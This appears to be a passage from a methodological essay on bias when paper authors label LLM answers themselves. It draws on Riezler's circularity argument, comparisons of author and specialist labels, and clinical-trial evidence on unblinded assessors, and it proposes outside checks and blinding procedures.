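Raad and colleagues acknowledge that the same people wrote the questions and judged the responses. They argue that predefined criteria, structured guidelines and high agreement reduce the risk of self-serving bias. The criteria and guidelines may well help, but high agreement does not protect against a bias that both annotators share.

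### Riezler's argument about circularity

Riezler (2014), in *On the problem of theoretical terms in empirical computational linguistics*, makes a more general objection, based on a problem from the philosophy of science. When every known way of measuring a quantity assumes that a particular theory is true, measurements of that quantity can't independently support the theory.

Riezler argues that research on language can become similarly circular when experts label examples according to a theory and then use the same theory to choose the features from which a program predicts the labels. If the program does well, this may only mean that the experts applied their theory consistently.

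Automatic grading can be circular in the same way. In EVOUNA, GPT-3.5 received the same reference answers as the annotators and a similar instruction, so its agreement with the annotators mainly shows that the rule is easy to follow. Adding a second annotator who follows the same rule does not remove this circularity.

The roles overlap more in the human rights study, where one team wrote the questions, the criteria, the labels and the instructions for the LLM judges. Even so, GPT-4o-mini matched about 89% of the clear labels with only a brief instruction to act as a human rights expert. The labels therefore don't depend heavily on details that only the authors knew. They could still reflect an interpretation of human rights that the authors and the model share.

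Riezler proposes that some of the data should not depend on the theory under test, and considers this necessary in addition to measuring reliability. Researchers can get such data from crowdsourcing, from annotations tied to a practical task, or from data "in the wild". For correctness labels, fact-based labels from people who have not seen the reference answers would serve a similar purpose.

### How authors' labels compare with other people's

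Nakamura and colleagues tested whether their own labels differed from those of outsiders. Three of the studies they repeated had original human labels for the same yes-or-no concept. They did not disagree with the original annotators significantly more often than with each other in any of the three. On the task with the vague instructions, they agreed with the original annotators slightly more than with each other.

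They also recruited five political scientists with doctorates and relevant expertise, who labelled texts from two other studies. Half were easier texts, on which language models largely agreed, and half were harder texts, on which the models disagreed. On the easier texts, the authors matched the specialists 90% of the time and each other 93% of the time. On the harder ones, the figures were about 56% and 60%.

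This is reassuring about authors who label separately, following written instructions. It is weaker evidence about authors who discuss cases as they label, because these three avoided doing so. The test is also easy to pass where the authors often disagreed. On the task with the vague instructions, any two of them gave the same label only 64% of the time, so an outsider could differ from them on a third of the texts without standing out. The specialists' comparison covered only 40 texts, and all the material was political.

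### Evidence by analogy from clinical trials

Medical researchers have measured the effect of an assessor's knowledge more directly. In a clinical trial, an outcome assessor judges how well each patient did, much as an annotator judges an answer. An assessor is "blinded" if they do not know which treatment the patient received.

*Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (2016) reports results from Hróbjartsson and colleagues, who compared blinded and unblinded assessors within the same trials on outcomes that required judgment. For yes-or-no outcomes, unblinded assessors produced odds ratios 0.64 times as large as those from blinded assessors (95% interval 0.43 to 0.96). An odds ratio below 1 here means that the treatment appears to help, and a lower ratio means a larger apparent benefit. If blinded assessors found an odds ratio of 0.80, unblinded assessors would typically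 find about 0.51. For outcomes measured on a scale, lack of blinding exaggerated the benefit by 0.23 standard deviations.

*Blinding in trials of interventional procedures is possible and worthwhile* reports that unblinded assessors tended to over-rate patients who had received the treatment. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* cites earlier reviews that estimated the exaggeration at 27% to 68%, depending on the type of outcome. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* warns that no analytical technique reliably corrects for this bias afterwards.

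Other evidence is weaker or points the other way. When reviewers combined objective and subjective outcomes from different trials, blinding made almost no difference, with a ratio of 1.01. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (2023) rates the evidence that unblinded assessors overestimate benefits as moderate certainty for comparisons within trials and low certainty for comparisons between trials. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* (2024) found that, across 858 trials, lack of blinding had no average effect on reported harms, even subjective ones. Assessors may have clearer hopes about a treatment's benefits than about its side effects, which would explain the difference.

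Deciding whether "Columbus" matches the reference answer "Cleveland" is more like reading an objective test result, so knowing which system gave the answer is unlikely to change the label. Deciding whether "1840s" is precise enough, or whether a long answer is acceptable overall, is closer to judging a subjective outcome. The risk of bias should be greatest when researchers grade such answers from their own system. These trials can't establish how large the bias would be in correctness labels, and they did not measure how it affects kappa.

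### Keeping the authors' knowledge

Authors probably understand their own task well because they know why its rules exist, and they have a strong reason to read carefully. The alternative is often a crowdworker with little training. Nakamura and colleagues found that on easy texts, crowdworkers matched the specialists 68% of the time, compared with 90% for the authors. On harder texts, the crowdworkers matched the specialists somewhat more often than the authors did, but with so few texts this may be chance.

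This is a good argument for having authors produce the labels, but other people can check them too. A capable outsider could label a sample using only the written guidelines and any references or sources they allow. Researchers could then report one kappa between two authors and another between an author and the outsider. A much lower second kappa would suggest that the authors' agreement depends on things they never wrote down. Labeling 200 answers would take less than six hours even at 100 seconds each, the slower average reported by Feng and colleagues' annotators.

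To hide which system wrote each answer, researchers can remove the systems' names, mix the answers, and give each annotator every system's answers to some of the questions. EVOUNA instead divided the work by system "for convenience".

The format of an answer can also reveal which system wrote it. Bing Chat's answers included source references, and some ended by offering more information. Wang and colleagues removed these features to avoid confusing the automatic graders. Removing them before human labelling would have helped to hide the system's identity, though FiD's very short answers would still have been recognisable.

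Authors can still discuss difficult cases while they pilot their guidelines. *Inter-annotator Agreement* recommends writing guidelines, testing their reliability, and revising them until the test succeeds, and only then labeling the full dataset. Authors can use disagreements in the pilot to find missing rules and add them to the guidelines. They should then calculate kappa on new answers, using labels that both annotators saved before discussing those answers.

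Clinical researchers already report much of this information. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* (2026) reviewed 18 trials whose outcomes depended on assessors' ratings. All 18 reported that the assessors were blinded, although five did not explain how. Authors who label answers could similarly state who the second annotator was and whether that person knew the first label, the system's name or the hypothesis.
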